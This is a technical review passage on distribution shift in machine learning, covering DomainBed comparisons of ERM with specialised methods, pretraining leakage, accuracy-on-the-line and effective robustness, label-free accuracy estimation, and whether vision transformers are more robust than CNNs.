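Earlier comparisons had favoured the specialised methods partly because the baseline was weak. Replacing ResNet-18, which many earlier papers used, with ResNet-50 raised ERM's score on PACS from 79.1% to 85.5%, a far larger gain than any specialised method added. We should also expect ties, since many of the methods become ERM when their penalty is close to zero. *ERM++* (2023) improved the baseline further. It uses validation data from the training domains to decide how long to train, then trains again with those data included. With this and other refinements, ERM beat two newer specialised methods, MIRO and DiWA, by about 1 point on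 five DomainBed datasets.

It is less clear why IRM and group DRO did so badly on DomainNet. Nguyen, Tran and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Subset-Shared Invariances for Domain Generalization with Mixture-of-Experts*, argue that requiring the same features in every domain discards information that only some domains share. Their objective subtracts a penalty for each pair of domains that can be distinguished from the features once the label is known. Adding domains adds pairs (three domains make 3, five make 10), so the best attainable value can only fall or stay the same. They also saw test accuracy rise and then fall as they added training domains on a fixed training budget. This could explain IRM's result on DomainNet, where it trains on five very different domains. But group DRO lost just as much there without requiring any shared features, so the explanation is at best incomplete.

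### How large a gain has to be

With three repeats of each method, a gain passes the usual 5% significance test if it is larger than about

2.8 × √(SE_A² + SE_B²),

where SE_A and SE_B are the standard errors of the two scores. On PACS a typical standard error in DomainBed is about 0.5, so a method has to beat ERM by about 2 points. On Terra Incognita it is about 1, which raises the threshold to 4 points. The average over seven datasets is steadier, and for CORAL against ERM the threshold is about 0.9 points, almost exactly CORAL's lead. The bar should be higher still for a method singled out as the best of thirteen.

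These thresholds cover only the sources of randomness that the researchers varied between runs. Many papers change the seed but keep the chosen settings, so their thresholds miss luck in the search. Differences in code or search ranges can matter more than the seed or search luck. The clearest example is MMD, a method that penalises differences between the domains' feature distributions. In the first version of their paper, Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz (2020) reported 49.3% for MMD on Terra Incognita and 39.4% on DomainNet. A year later the figures were 42.2% and 23.4%, a change many times larger than the original standard errors.

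Repeating runs with different seeds also doesn't show what would happen on a fifth domain. CORAL's 0.7-point lead on PACS comes from a gain of 3.6 points on paintings. It gained 0.3 points on photographs and was slightly worse than ERM on cartoons and sketches. More repeats would measure these four differences better, but they wouldn't add any new domains.

### Leakage through pretraining

DomainBed starts from a network pretrained on more than a million labelled ImageNet photographs. In *Rethinking the Evaluation Protocol of Domain Generalization*, Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2023) argue that photographs are therefore hardly an unseen domain. To test this, they compared full fine-tuning with a linear probe, which leaves the pretrained features unchanged. If accuracy on the held-out domain comes from what the model learns on the training domains, fine-tuning should be clearly more accurate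 than the probe.

Fine-tuning was more accurate than a linear probe on PACS sketches, by 77.1% to 45.9%, but the two were about level on PACS photographs, at 97.4% and 97.7% respectively. On OfficeHome, which has pictures of everyday objects in four styles, the probe was ahead on average, by 67.9% to 65.5%. The probe generally did worse relative to fine-tuning when the images were less similar to ImageNet. By a standard measure of distance between image collections, PACS paintings are 128 from ImageNet, cartoons 149 and sketches 210, and the probe's accuracy was lower than fine-tuning's by 17%, 33% and 40% respectively.

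A supervised ViT-B/16 behaved the same way on OfficeHome, with 74.1% for the probe and 73.5% for fine-tuning, so switching to a transformer does not remove the problem. After self-supervised pretraining, which uses images without labels, fine-tuning the ViT instead beat the probe, 68.0% to 61.0%.

Yu and colleagues therefore recommend self-supervised pretraining or none at all. Their evidence for leakage is good but not conclusive. Fine-tuning can damage useful features, as they acknowledge, and that alone could make a linear probe outperform fine-tuning. Self-supervised features may also be harder for a linear classifier to use, which would make the probe do worse whether or not anything had leaked. The self-supervised models also still learned from ImageNet's photographs.

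### Leakage through the search

Yu and colleagues also object that DomainBed does not fully isolate the test domain. Researchers choose in advance which range of settings to search, and they may have learned from earlier test results which ranges work. Test labels would then have influenced the search, though the published protocol would not show it.

Their remedy is to test each trained model on several domains at once, because settings that happen to suit sketches are unlikely to suit every other domain too. They measured the possible leak as the difference between oracle selection and validation on the training domains. With one test domain, the leak ranged from 0.07 to 1.26 points in four experiments on DomainNet and NICO++. Choosing a model for three domains together reduced it by 35 to 79%. A leak of 1.26 points is small, but larger than CORAL's average lead over ERM.

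Yu and colleagues then reran ten methods with both changes. Only DomainNet and NICO++ have enough domains to test on two at a time, so PACS and the other small datasets kept a single test domain. They dropped Terra Incognita because its results fluctuated too much, which also removed the only camera-trap data from the comparison.

| Method | ResNet-50, labelled pretraining (%) | ResNet-50, self-supervised (%) | ViT-B/16, self-supervised (%) |
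|---|---|---|---|
| SWAD | 72.9 | 69.0 | 73.8 |
| CORAL | 70.9 | 67.8 | 71.9 |
| Fishr | 70.2 | 65.4 | 71.8 |
| SagNet | 70.2 | 65.2 | 71.2 |
| ERM | 69.6 | 65.7 | 71.8 |
| RSC | 69.0 | 67.9 | 72.0 |
| Group DRO | 67.6 | 64.9 | 71.3 |
| IRM | 67.5 | 65.5 | 71.6 |

The scores are averages over five datasets. RSC, which discards the most active features during training, rose from seventh place to second with both self-supervised models. Fishr fell from third to eighth with the ResNet and to sixth with the ViT. Yu and colleagues take such changes as a sign that the old ranking was unreliable. For the ViT, though, the ranks mean little because all the methods in the table except SWAD score within 0.8 points of each other. The choice among these methods mattered much less for the ViT than for the ResNet.

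They also compared each ranking with one from models trained without any pretraining. The rank correlation was 0.26 for labelled pretraining and about 0.6 for both self-supervised versions. These results favour their proposal, but with only ten methods, a correlation must reach about 0.65 to be distinguishable from zero.

SWAD is the main exception to the rule that nothing beats ERM. It averages a model's weights over many training steps, to reach a region where small changes to the weights barely affect the loss. It beat ERM by 3.3 points with the self-supervised ResNet and by 2.0 with the ViT, well above the variation between seeds. Unlike IRM and CORAL, it isn't designed to find what the domains have in common, so its success isn't evidence for that approach.

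### Nine methods on video, sound and text

The same doubts apply to models that combine several kinds of input. In *Are We Making Progress in Multimodal Domain Generalization?*, Dong, Li and colleagues (2026) trained 7,402 networks to compare ERM and eight specialised methods under one protocol, MMDG-Bench. For each method and dataset, they tried the default settings and ten random combinations of settings, chose the best using validation data from the training domains, and retrained it with two more seeds.

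Their data cover actions filmed in three kitchens (EPIC-Kitchens), actions performed by humans, animals and cartoon figures (HAC), motor faults under four operating conditions (HUST) and the sentiment of recorded speakers. The last column below gives results for models trained on the test domain itself, as an estimate of what is achievable.

| Data | ERM (%) | MOOSA (%) | MBCD (%) | Trained on the test domain (%) |
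|---|---|---|---|---|
| EPIC-Kitchens, video and audio | 59.8 | 63.8 | 64.9 | 71.1 |
| HAC, video and audio | 68.9 | 71.0 | 70.2 | 92.8 |
| HUST, vibration and sound | 69.9 | 78.2 | 69.1 | 99.9 |
| Sentiment, video, audio and text | 65.6 | 66.6 | 62.3 | 75.2 |

Dong and colleagues conclude that no specialised method is best everywhere, and their results support this, since MBCD led on EPIC-Kitchens and came last on HUST. Their other conclusion, that these methods offer only marginal gains over ERM, is too strong. MOOSA, which adds training tasks such as predicting one kind of input from another, had a higher average than ERM in all ten main comparisons, by 1.0 to 8.3 points. But MOOSA stands out only in hindsight, and eight of the comparisons reuse two datasets with different combinations of inputs. The main results also omit the spread between seeds, so the 1-point gain on sentiment could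 easily be noise, though the 8-point gain on HUST probably is not.

Rankings also depended on the quality of the test data. When Dong and colleagues blurred the HAC videos, all the methods lost between 8 and 13 points, and SimMMDG dropped from second place to seventh. A method chosen on clean data from an unseen domain may therefore be a poor choice for blurry video.

Pretraining mattered more than any of the eight methods on HAC. A large CLIP model scored 91.1% zero-shot, about 20 points above MOOSA, although its web data may well have included cartoons and animals. On EPIC-Kitchens the same model scored 33.0%, far below ERM. The best general-purpose model tested there, a small Qwen2.5-VL from 2025, reached 39.7%, and current models may do better.

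### Choosing without a validation domain

Since validation accuracy is unreliable, researchers have looked for other signs that a model will stay accurate under shift. SWAD's results suggest sharpness, which is how much the loss rises when the weights change slightly. In *Generalization Measures under Controlled Covariate Shift*, Nakai, Fadhloun and colleagues (2026) tested many such measures on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. They trained three kinds of CNN with many combinations of settings and computed every measure from the original data alone. Then they tested the models on corrupted pictures and on sequences of small perturbations.

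To see whether a measure ranks models correctly, they varied one setting at a time and compared every pair of the resulting models. Kendall's τ is the number of correctly ordered pairs minus the number of wrongly ordered pairs, divided by the total number of pairs. If three learning rates give three models and the measure orders two of the three pairs correctly, τ is (2 − 1)/3, or 0.33. A measure can have a good average and still fail on some settings, so they also checked how often each measure got the order wrong for each setting.

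Measures that worked on clean test images did not reliably work on altered ones. Sharpness and the model's sensitivity to small changes in its input were among the best single measures for choosing a model, but the ranking of the leading families of measures changed with the architecture. Nakai and colleagues advise against using any one measure as a general substitute for testing under the intended shift.

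Their selection test favours models with a small gap between training accuracy and accuracy on altered pictures. A small gap can go with low accuracy on both, as with zero-shot CLIP on the camera-trap pictures. They largely avoid this problem in the main analysis by including only models with an average loss of at most 0.01. Each misclassified picture adds a loss of at least 0.69, so if that average loss and the training accuracy come from the same pictures, every included model classifies at least 98.5% of them correctly. Ranking these models by the gap is then almost the same as ranking them by accuracy on altered pictures.

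However, Nakai and colleagues chose the 0.01 cut-off after the fact and call the resulting rankings exploratory. They did not test transformers or natural shifts, so it is still unknown whether one could use sharpness to choose the right ViT for a new hospital or camera.

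## Why accuracy under shift follows ordinary accuracy

For many shifts, a model's ID accuracy is the best predictor of its OOD accuracy. A line fitted to the ID and OOD accuracies of other models can predict a model's OOD accuracy from its ID accuracy, and researchers often measure robustness by how far the model's actual OOD accuracy exceeds that prediction.

### From two test sets to a line

Recht and colleagues noticed the pattern when they rebuilt the test sets of ImageNet and CIFAR-10. The models ranked in almost the same order on the new pictures as on the old ones. On ImageNet the results lay close to the line

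new accuracy = 1.11 × original accuracy − 20.2 points.

A slope above 1 means that better models lost less accuracy. The slope was steeper on CIFAR-10, at 1.69. Accuracy there fell from 98.4% to 95.5% for the best model and from 85.6% to 73.1% for an older method that uses no neural network.

A straight line in plain accuracy cannot hold over the whole range. For a model with 10% accuracy on ImageNet, the formula gives a new accuracy of −9%. Recht and colleagues got a better fit after a probit transform, written Φ⁻¹, where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. The probit of 50% is 0, that of 80% is 0.84, that of 90% is 1.28 and that of 99% is 2.33. On this scale the step from 90% to 99% is larger than the step from 50% to 80%. The line becomes

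Φ⁻¹(OOD accuracy) = a Φ⁻¹(ID accuracy) + b.

Taori and colleagues found similar lines on test sets not designed to match ImageNet. They used the logit transform, which has nearly the same shape as the probit, and fitted each line to 78 standard ImageNet models. R², the share of the variation in transformed OOD accuracy that the line accounts for, was 1.00 for ImageNet-V2, 0.95 for ObjectNet, and 0.95 and 0.83 for two sets of video frames. Most techniques meant to increase robustness did not raise models above these lines.

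### More than 3,000 models

In *Accuracy on the Line*, Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021) tested how widely the pattern holds. They trained more than 3,000 models, including CNNs, vision transformers and older methods such as nearest neighbours and random forests. They tested each model on held-out data from its training distribution and on shifted data, then plotted one score against the other on probit scales. Including checkpoints saved during training, this gave about 100,000 test results.

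| Training data | Shifted test data | R² | Models |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10.2, a rebuilt test set | 0.997 | 1,060 |
| CIFAR-10 | CINIC-10, pictures taken from ImageNet | 0.991 | 949 |
| CIFAR-10 | Artificial fog | 0.990 | 790 |
| CIFAR-10 | Changed brightness | 0.940 | 519 |
| ImageNet | ImageNet-V2 | 0.996 | 219 |
| YCB-Objects, rendered household objects | New surface textures | 0.975 | 39 |
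| FMoW-WILDS, satellite images | Later years | 0.984 | 162 |
| iWildCam-WILDS, pretrained models | New camera traps | 0.881 | 66 |
| iWildCam-WILDS, models trained from scratch | New camera traps | 0.536 | 63 |

The satellite score is accuracy in the world region where the model is least accurate, and the camera-trap score is macro F1, so the pattern also holds for measures other than average accuracy.

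Many changes to a model or its training shift its ID and OOD accuracy together, so the model stays on the same line. Using CIFAR-10.2 as the shifted test set, Miller and colleagues varied model size, regularisation and optimiser settings. They also tested networks after every pass through the training data, and trained others on random subsets of between 1% and 80% of CIFAR-10. R² was 0.99 in each experiment. More data of the same kind therefore raised OOD accuracy only by the amount that the gain in ID accuracy predicted. The same held for CINIC-10, fog, the rendered objects and the satellite images.

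Older theory did not predict such regularity. Its typical result is a bound,

|ID accuracy − OOD accuracy| ≤ d,

where d is a distance between the two distributions. If d is 0.3, a model with 80% ID accuracy could have any OOD accuracy from 50% to 100%. The bound is tight only when the two accuracies are almost equal, whereas real models can lose a lot of accuracy and still lose a predictable amount.

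Even when R² is high, models can deviate from the line by amounts that matter, because R² depends on how widely the models' accuracies are spread. Suppose the probits of OOD accuracy have a standard deviation of 0.5. With an R² of 0.984, models then typically deviate from the line by 0.063, or about 2.5 percentage points for a model near 50% accuracy. Researchers often argue over smaller gains, such as CORAL's 0.9-point lead over ERM in DomainBed.

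### Where the line breaks

The clearest exception is Camelyon17-WILDS, in which a model detects tumours in patches of tissue from a hospital it has not seen. Miller and colleagues found that models with 95% ID accuracy, measured on familiar hospitals, had OOD accuracies from about 50%, which is chance, to 95%. Averaging each model over ten training runs did not remove the variation, and pretraining on ImageNet did not strengthen the correlation. Strong data augmentation, which trains on altered copies of the images, reduced the variation but did not remove it.

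One possible cause is that patches from the same slide or hospital look alike, so a large test set contains few independent cases. Miller and colleagues simulated this on CIFAR-10 by building data from a few pictures and many altered copies of them. Shrinking the effective size of the test set made out-of-distribution accuracy vary much more than shrinking that of the training set.

The effect of pretraining depended on the shift. For satellite images and CIFAR-10.2, fine-tuned ImageNet models were more accurate than models trained from scratch but lay on the same line. For camera traps, they followed a different line, and its position also depended on weight decay, which penalises large weights. Miller and colleagues suggest, but did not test, that ImageNet's varied viewpoints help a model handle a new camera angle but not satellite images, which are all taken from above.

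They also used ImageNet models to classify CIFAR-10 pictures without any training on CIFAR-10, so training gave these models no advantage on the original test set over the rebuilt one. Their line was closer to equal accuracy on both sets but still below it. Part of the usual drop therefore seems to come from learning the peculiarities of CIFAR-10, and part from harder pictures in the rebuilt set. CLIP models did slightly better on the rebuilt set than the ordinary line predicts.

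*DeconDTN-Toolkit* (2026) reports another exception under provenance shift, in which the distribution of labels within each data source changes. Across five runs with different random seeds, worst-group ID accuracy did not reliably predict worst-group OOD accuracy. But five runs that differ only in their seeds may have ID scores too similar to show a linear relationship.

### Why a line might appear

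Recht and colleagues offer a simple explanation in which one test set is just harder than another. Each model j has a skill s_j and each picture a difficulty τ, and the model classifies the picture correctly with probability Φ(s_j − τ). If difficulty is normally distributed with mean μ and variance σ², averaging over the pictures gives

accuracy of model j = Φ((s_j − μ) / √(σ² + 1)).

The probit of accuracy is therefore a linear function of skill on any such test set. Eliminating s_j from the equations for two test sets leaves a line with

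slope = √(σ₁² + 1) / √(σ₂² + 1) and intercept = (μ₁ − μ₂) / √(σ₂² + 1).

For example, if both variances are 1 and the new pictures are harder by 0.5 on average, the slope is 1 and the intercept is −0.35. A model that scores 82.9% on the original pictures should then score 72.5% on the new ones, and a model that scores 56.5% should score 42.5%. In Recht and colleagues' ImageNet study, the best model and AlexNet had these original accuracies, and they scored 72.2% and 44.0% on the new pictures.

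The fit is good for such a crude account, but Recht and colleagues warn against taking it as the true explanation. The account assumes that models differ only in skill, which would rule out a model that recognised sketches unusually well for its accuracy on photographs.

Miller and colleagues show how a line can arise when the inputs change in a more specific way. They consider two equally common classes, y = +1 and y = −1. An input x is a list of d numbers, normally distributed around μ for one class and −μ for the other, with variance σ² in every direction. A linear classifier with weights θ predicts y to be the sign of θᵀx.

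1. The classifier is right when yθᵀx is positive. This quantity has mean θᵀμ and standard deviation σ‖θ‖, so Φ⁻¹(ID accuracy) = θᵀμ / (σ‖θ‖).
2. The shift replaces μ by αμ + βΔ and σ by γσ, where Δ is a random direction of length 1.
3. Repeating the calculation from step 1 gives Φ⁻¹(OOD accuracy) = (α/γ) Φ⁻¹(ID accuracy) + (β/γσ) θᵀΔ/‖θ‖.
4. The factor θᵀΔ/‖θ‖ is the cosine of the angle between the weights and the random direction. In many dimensions a random direction is nearly perpendicular to any fixed one, and the cosine is typically about 1/√d. What remains is a line with slope α/γ.

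Their theorem puts a number on the deviation. With probability at least 1 − δ, the probit of OOD accuracy is within

(β/γσ) √(2 ln(2/δ) / d)

of the line. Take α = 0.7, β = 0.5 and γ = 1, the values in their simulation, and let σ = 1. A classifier with 90% ID accuracy should then have about 81.5% OOD accuracy. In 100,000 dimensions the 95% margin is about 0.1 percentage points, but in ten dimensions it runs from 68% to 91%.

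The argument assumes that the shift is unrelated to the classifier's weights. Pretraining data that contain information about the shift can violate this assumption and raise a model above the line. An adversary who knows the models can also violate it by choosing a shift direction that lowers some models' accuracy more than others'. The theorem gives a line without an intercept, so it explains why the relation is linear but not why accuracy falls as much as it does on sets such as ImageNet-V2.

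The theory does help explain one exception, random noise. Suppose the inputs vary much more in some directions than in others. One classifier uses a feature with a class mean of 1 and a variance of 1. Another uses a feature with a mean of 0.1 and a variance of 0.01. Both have a probit of 1, or 84% accuracy. Adding noise with variance 0.25 in every direction lowers the first classifier's accuracy to 81% and the second's to 58%. ID accuracy cannot predict this difference. If the noise instead varies in proportion to the data, it divides both probits by the same number and the linear relationship holds.

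Miller and colleagues checked this on CIFAR-10. R² was 0.44 with equal noise in every direction and 0.93 with noise that had the same covariance as the images.

### Effective robustness

Taori and colleagues use the line as a baseline for measuring robustness. Let β(x) now be the OOD accuracy that the baseline predicts for a model with ID accuracy x. For a probit line,

β(x) = Φ(a Φ⁻¹(x) + b),

and the effective robustness of a model f is

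ρ(f) = OOD accuracy of f − β(ID accuracy of f).

Suppose that a set of reference models gives a = 0.9 and b = −0.5. For a model with 80% ID accuracy, the probit is 0.842, the line gives 0.9 × 0.842 − 0.5 = 0.257, and Φ(0.257) is 60.2%. Here are three invented models:

| Model | ID accuracy (%) | OOD accuracy (%) | Gap (points) | Predicted OOD accuracy (%) | Effective robustness (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
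| A | 90 | 72 | 18 | 74.3 | −2.3 |
| B | 80 | 64 | 16 | 60.2 | +3.8 |
| C | 30 | 17 | 13 | 16.6 | +0.4 |

Model A has the highest OOD accuracy, C has the smallest gap, and B has the highest effective robustness. A is the best choice for someone who only needs correct labels on the new data. B is more interesting to a researcher, because whatever put it above the line might also help a more accurate model. A model with 90% ID accuracy that was the same distance above the line on the probit scale would reach about 77% on the new data.

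The gap between in-distribution (ID) accuracy and accuracy under shift is a poor measure of robustness because it varies with ID accuracy even when effective robustness stays the same. Models exactly on this baseline all have zero effective robustness, but their gaps are 19, 20 and 5 points at ID accuracies of 50%, 80% and 99%.

Effective robustness has often been small. Among models with more than 76% accuracy on ImageNet, Taori and colleagues found the highest values in models trained on much more data, such as 2.1 points for a CNN trained on 11,000 ImageNet classes and 1.5 points for CNNs trained on a billion Instagram pictures. More data did not guarantee a gain, since one CNN trained on 300 million pictures had an effective robustness of −0.23 points.

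A model can have high effective robustness without being useful. If a model with 1,000 classes lies on the invented baseline at 90% ID and 74.3% OOD accuracy, replacing half its answers with random guesses lowers these accuracies to about 45% and 37%. The baseline predicts only 27% OOD accuracy for a model with 45% ID accuracy, so the guesses raise effective robustness from zero to about 10 points. Miller and colleagues note that mixing in random answers lifts models above the line in this way.

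Taori and colleagues therefore also report relative robustness, the change in OOD accuracy that a technique causes. A technique is clearly useful only if its effective and relative robustness are both positive. In the example, relative robustness is −37 points. Real models trained to resist adversarial attacks, which are tiny pixel changes chosen to fool a model, showed a similar pattern. On a test that counts the worst answer among neighbouring video frames, their effective robustness averaged 6.7 points and their relative robustness −8.5.

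### What the baseline depends on

Effective robustness is always measured relative to a set of reference models. If another set gave a slope of 1.0 instead of 0.9 and the same intercept, the scores of A, B and C would change to −6.3, +0.6 and +1.7, and C would rank first. This choice of reference set arises in practice in the camera-trap results, where pretrained models and models trained from scratch give different baselines.

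The baseline is least certain at accuracies beyond those of the reference models. A logit line that agrees with the invented probit line at ID accuracies of 60% and 80% predicts 92.9% OOD accuracy at an ID accuracy of 98%, while the probit line predicts 91.1%. This difference of almost 2 points comes only from the choice of transform, and it is about as large as the effective robustness of Taori and colleagues' best models. The best ImageNet model in Recht and colleagues' study had 82.9% accuracy, so applying a baseline from that period to much stronger models requires extrapolating far beyond the reference models.

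Wrong labels in the test set can even reverse the sign of effective robustness. In November 2026, *Hard or Mislabeled?* reported testing this on ImageNet-Hard, a set of images that models tend to get wrong, using 67 classifiers trained on labelled images as the baseline. The mean effective robustness of 22 zero-shot image-text models was −3.7 points with the original labels and +2.1 with corrected labels. For 14 models with large-scale pretraining, the mean rose from +1.3 to +2.8. Kendall's τ between the models' scores under the two sets of labels was 0.51, so about a quarter of all pairs of models changed order.

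ImageNet-Hard's creators used CLIP to select the pictures, so the dataset's wrong labels may have lowered the scores of models like CLIP the most. *Hard or Mislabeled?* offers this as an untested explanation. If it is correct, the selection bias is the same one that makes ImageNet-A unfair to models resembling ResNet-50.

### Models trained on different data

In-distribution (ID) accuracy is ambiguous when the models being compared were trained on different data. ImageNet's test set is in-distribution for a model trained on ImageNet but not for CLIP. Shi, Carlini and colleagues (2023) showed in *Effective Robustness against Natural Distribution Shifts for Models with Different Training Data* that the choice of test set for measuring ID accuracy can change which model looks more robust.

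Shi and colleagues compared ImageNet models with CLIP models trained on YFCC-15M, a set of 15 million captioned images, using ImageNet-V2 as the out-of-distribution (OOD) test. When they plotted OOD accuracy against ImageNet accuracy, the YFCC models were mostly above the ImageNet models and seemed more robust. They then made a test set from YFCC by matching captions to ImageNet's class names. When they plotted OOD accuracy against accuracy on this set, the ImageNet models were mostly above the YFCC models. Each group looked robust when the in-distribution (ID) test came from the other group's training data, because an unfamiliar ID test lowers a model's ID accuracy and therefore its predicted OOD accuracy.

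Their remedy is to use both ID accuracies, x and y, and fit a plane:

logit(predicted OOD accuracy) = w₁ logit(x) + w₂ logit(y) + c.

To estimate the weights, they trained models on subsets of each dataset and on mixtures of the two. Effective robustness is then the distance between a model's accuracy under shift and the accuracy the plane predicts. They repeated the comparison with 15 million pictures from LAION.

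| Comparison | Test set | R² with ImageNet accuracy only | R² with both ID accuracies |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet and YFCC | ImageNet-V2 | 0.990 | 0.999 |
| ImageNet and YFCC | ImageNet-R | 0.879 | 0.965 |
| ImageNet and LAION | ImageNet-R | 0.216 | 0.982 |
| ImageNet and LAION | ImageNet-Sketch | 0.281 | 0.937 |
| ImageNet and LAION | ObjectNet | 0.849 | 0.906 |

Over four OOD test sets, the average effective robustness of the LAION models fell from 5.96 points to zero, and that of the YFCC models fell from 2.59 to 0.77. Adding a second predictor always improves a fit, so models not used in the fit provide a better test. For LAION-trained CLIP models that Shi and colleagues downloaded from another project, average effective robustness fell from 22.6 points to 1.3. On ImageNet-R it fell from 39.8 to 7.5, still a sizeable advantage.

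Shi and colleagues conclude that zero-shot CLIP models are generally no more robust than standard classifiers after accounting for all the ID accuracies. LAION models can still have a practical advantage. If LAION contains drawings, accuracy on LAION partly measures how well a model recognises drawings. The plane can then predict a LAION model's high score on ImageNet-R, so its effective robustness is close to zero, but it recognises drawings much better than an ImageNet model with the same ImageNet accuracy.

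The remedy also requires a test set for each model's training distribution, which outsiders cannot build when a company keeps its data private. Shi and colleagues compared only two training datasets at a time because fitting the baseline to more would require training many more models. They also assume that the in-distribution test sets are closer to each other than to the out-of-distribution test set. They note that web data may already overlap with the out-of-distribution sets.

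### Estimating accuracy without labels

Fitting any of these baselines requires labelled OOD data, which a hospital or ecologist may not have. In *Agreement-on-the-Line*, Baek, Jiang and colleagues (2022) estimated the line without OOD labels by using the agreement between models. Two models' agreement is the share of inputs to which they give the same label, whether or not that label is correct, so it can be computed from unlabelled inputs.

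After a probit transform, OOD agreement between pairs of neural networks was also close to a linear function of ID agreement. This held on the shifts where OOD accuracy was close to linear in ID accuracy, and on those shifts the two lines had nearly the same slope and intercept.

| Shifted test set | Accuracy line: slope, intercept | R² | Agreement line: slope, intercept | R² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
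| ImageNet-V2 | 0.946, −0.309 | 0.997 | 0.972, −0.274 | 0.993 |
| FMoW-WILDS | 0.952, −0.163 | 0.998 | 0.954, −0.121 | 0.995 |
| iWildCam-WILDS | 0.700, −0.037 | 0.738 | 0.411, −0.094 | 0.424 |
| Camelyon17-WILDS | 0.373, 0.046 | 0.263 | 0.381, 0.075 | 0.226 |

The simpler of their two methods, ALine-S, works as follows:

1. Run several models on labelled ID data and unlabelled OOD data.
2. For every pair of models, compute agreement on each dataset.
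3. Fit a line to the probits of these agreements. If the fit is poor, do not trust the estimate.
4. Put a model's ID accuracy into this line to estimate its OOD accuracy.

For a model with 80% accuracy on ImageNet, the agreement line in the table gives 70.7% on ImageNet-V2, while the accuracy line gives 68.7%. The 2-point difference matches the method's average error on that test set.

A second version, ALine-D, also uses the particular model's agreement with the others. For each pair of models h and h′, it assumes that

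mean probit of their OOD accuracies = probit of OOD agreement + a × (mean probit of their ID accuracies − probit of ID agreement),

where a is the slope of the agreement line. With at least three models there are enough equations to solve for each model's OOD accuracy. Its average error was 1.3 points on the satellite images and 2.1 on ImageNet-V2, but about 5 points on iWildCam and Camelyon17. Users do not need a large collection of models, because checkpoints from a single training run also work. They gave an average error of 2.2 points on CIFAR-10.1, another rebuilt test set, and 3.6 on ImageNet-V2.

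Agreement and accuracy follow the same line, which is surprising because two models can agree on a wrong answer. Baek and colleagues could not explain this, and the match in slope and intercept did not hold for older methods such as random forests. Estimating accuracy from agreement should fail when a shift makes many networks give the same wrong answer, such as the same wrong label for cows on a beach, because their agreement stays high while their accuracy falls.

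### How the estimates hold up

Later comparisons confirm that such failures occur. *ODP-Bench* (Yu, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested ten label-free estimators on 29 OOD datasets with 1,444 models. For each dataset, it computed the rank correlation between each estimator's scores and the models' true accuracies. The table below includes agreement and two of the other stronger methods, ATC and COTT. ATC sets a confidence threshold on ID data and estimates accuracy as the share of OOD inputs above it. COTT measures how far the predicted labels on the OOD data are from the true mix of labels in the ID data.

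| Test set | Agreement | ATC | COTT | Estimators above 0.7 (of ten) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10-C (corruptions) | 0.99 | 0.95 | 0.99 | 9 |
| ImageNet-V2 | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 5 |
| PACS (styles) | 0.91 | 0.71 | 0.64 | 5 |
| FMoW (satellite images) | 0.86 | 0.96 | 0.96 | 4 |
| iWildCam (new cameras) | 0.51 | 0.67 | 0.62 | 0 |
| Terra Incognita (new cameras) | 0.42 | 0.37 | −0.06 | 0 |
| Camelyon17 (new hospital) | −0.64 | 0.30 | 0.67 | 2 |
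| CheXpert (chest X-rays of ill women) | −0.53 | 0.05 | −0.85 | 1 |

Agreement had a correlation above 0.7 on 20 of the 29 datasets, more than any other method. But its correlation was negative on Camelyon17 and CheXpert, so the model with the highest estimate would tend to be a bad one. None of the ten methods reached 0.7 on either camera-trap dataset. The ten don't include ID accuracy itself, which would rank models well wherever accuracy under shift closely follows it. High correlations on datasets such as ImageNet-V2 are therefore weak evidence that the estimators add anything to ID accuracy.

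Yu, Li and colleagues attribute the worst failures to spurious correlations. In the training data of one face dataset, most blond people are women, and models confidently label blond men as not blond. To check this explanation, they split PACS by class, which creates subgroups without such a correlation. Agreement still ranked models well on most of these subgroups. They also found that most of the estimators, but not ATC, did worse on ViT-B/16 models than on ResNet-50 models on PACS.

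If all the models share a bias, an outside model might expose it. Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging Domain Expertise and Generalization for Performance Estimation*, use CLIP for this. They first rescale CLIP's confidence to match that of the model under test, then average the two models' predictions, giving more weight to the more confident one. They count an answer as probably wrong if its fit to this average falls below a threshold set on labelled ID data. Their estimates had a mean error of 6.53 points, hardly better than COTT's 6.72. Replacing CLIP with SigLIP, a similar image-text model, raised the error to 7.32, so the benefit depends on which outside model is used.

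*Operadic consistency* (2026) predicts language models' accuracy from the consistency of their answers to multi-step reasoning questions. The average error was 3.0 points and the largest was 13.1. But the prediction line came from other models' labelled results on the same datasets, so these results do not test whether the method works on a new distribution.

*Can Circuit Alignment Predict OOD Generalization?* (2026) instead uses a score computed from a model's internal circuits. On three PACS test domains, its rank correlation with OOD accuracy was between 0.88 and 0.93. In these experiments, models trained with IRM had high scores and high accuracy, while ERM models were low on both. In DomainBed, however, ERM was 2 points more accurate than IRM on PACS. The score may therefore partly reflect a model's training method, and a fairer test would compare models trained with the same method.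 On one DomainNet domain, IRM models with similar scores differed by up to 15 points in accuracy.

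## Whether attention makes image models more robust

Vision transformers caught up with the best CNNs on ImageNet in 2020. Over the next year, several groups reported that transformers were also more robust to distribution shift, and many researchers credited self-attention. But the transformers and CNNs in these comparisons often also differed in pretraining data, augmentation, optimiser, size or ImageNet accuracy, any of which can change a model's out-of-distribution accuracy.

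### Why attention might help

Naseer, Ranasinghe and colleagues (2021), in *Intriguing Properties of Vision Transformers*, point to two differences between attention and convolution. Attention can combine information from more distant parts of an image, and it computes its weights separately for each image, whereas a convolutional filter applies the same weights to every image. A transformer might therefore ignore a damaged part of an image and use the rest.

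"Intriguing Properties of Vision Transformers" compares how well image models classify ImageNet pictures when random squares are blacked out. With half of each picture's 196 squares hidden, the small transformer DeiT-S still classified 70% of the pictures correctly, compared with 0.1% for ResNet-50, a convolutional network of about the same size.

The test probably exaggerates the difference because its squares coincide with the transformer's patches. Each token is either intact or blank, while a CNN's filters run into sharp artificial edges all over the picture. In *Vision Transformers are Robust Learners*, Paul and Chen (2021) masked random square regions instead, using larger models with more pretraining data, and neither model's accuracy collapsed. At the heaviest setting, 50%, the transformer scored 60.4% and the CNN 52.0%, but the transformer had already led by 4 points on unmasked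 pictures.

Training can also teach a model to tolerate local damage. In *Are Transformers More Robust Than CNNs?* (2021), Bai, Mei and colleagues covered up to 10% of each picture with textured patches designed to cause errors. DeiT-S kept 47.7% accuracy and ResNet-50 only 19.7%. But DeiT-S had trained with CutMix, which pastes pieces of one training picture into another. When ResNet-50 was also trained with CutMix, it reached 49.1%.

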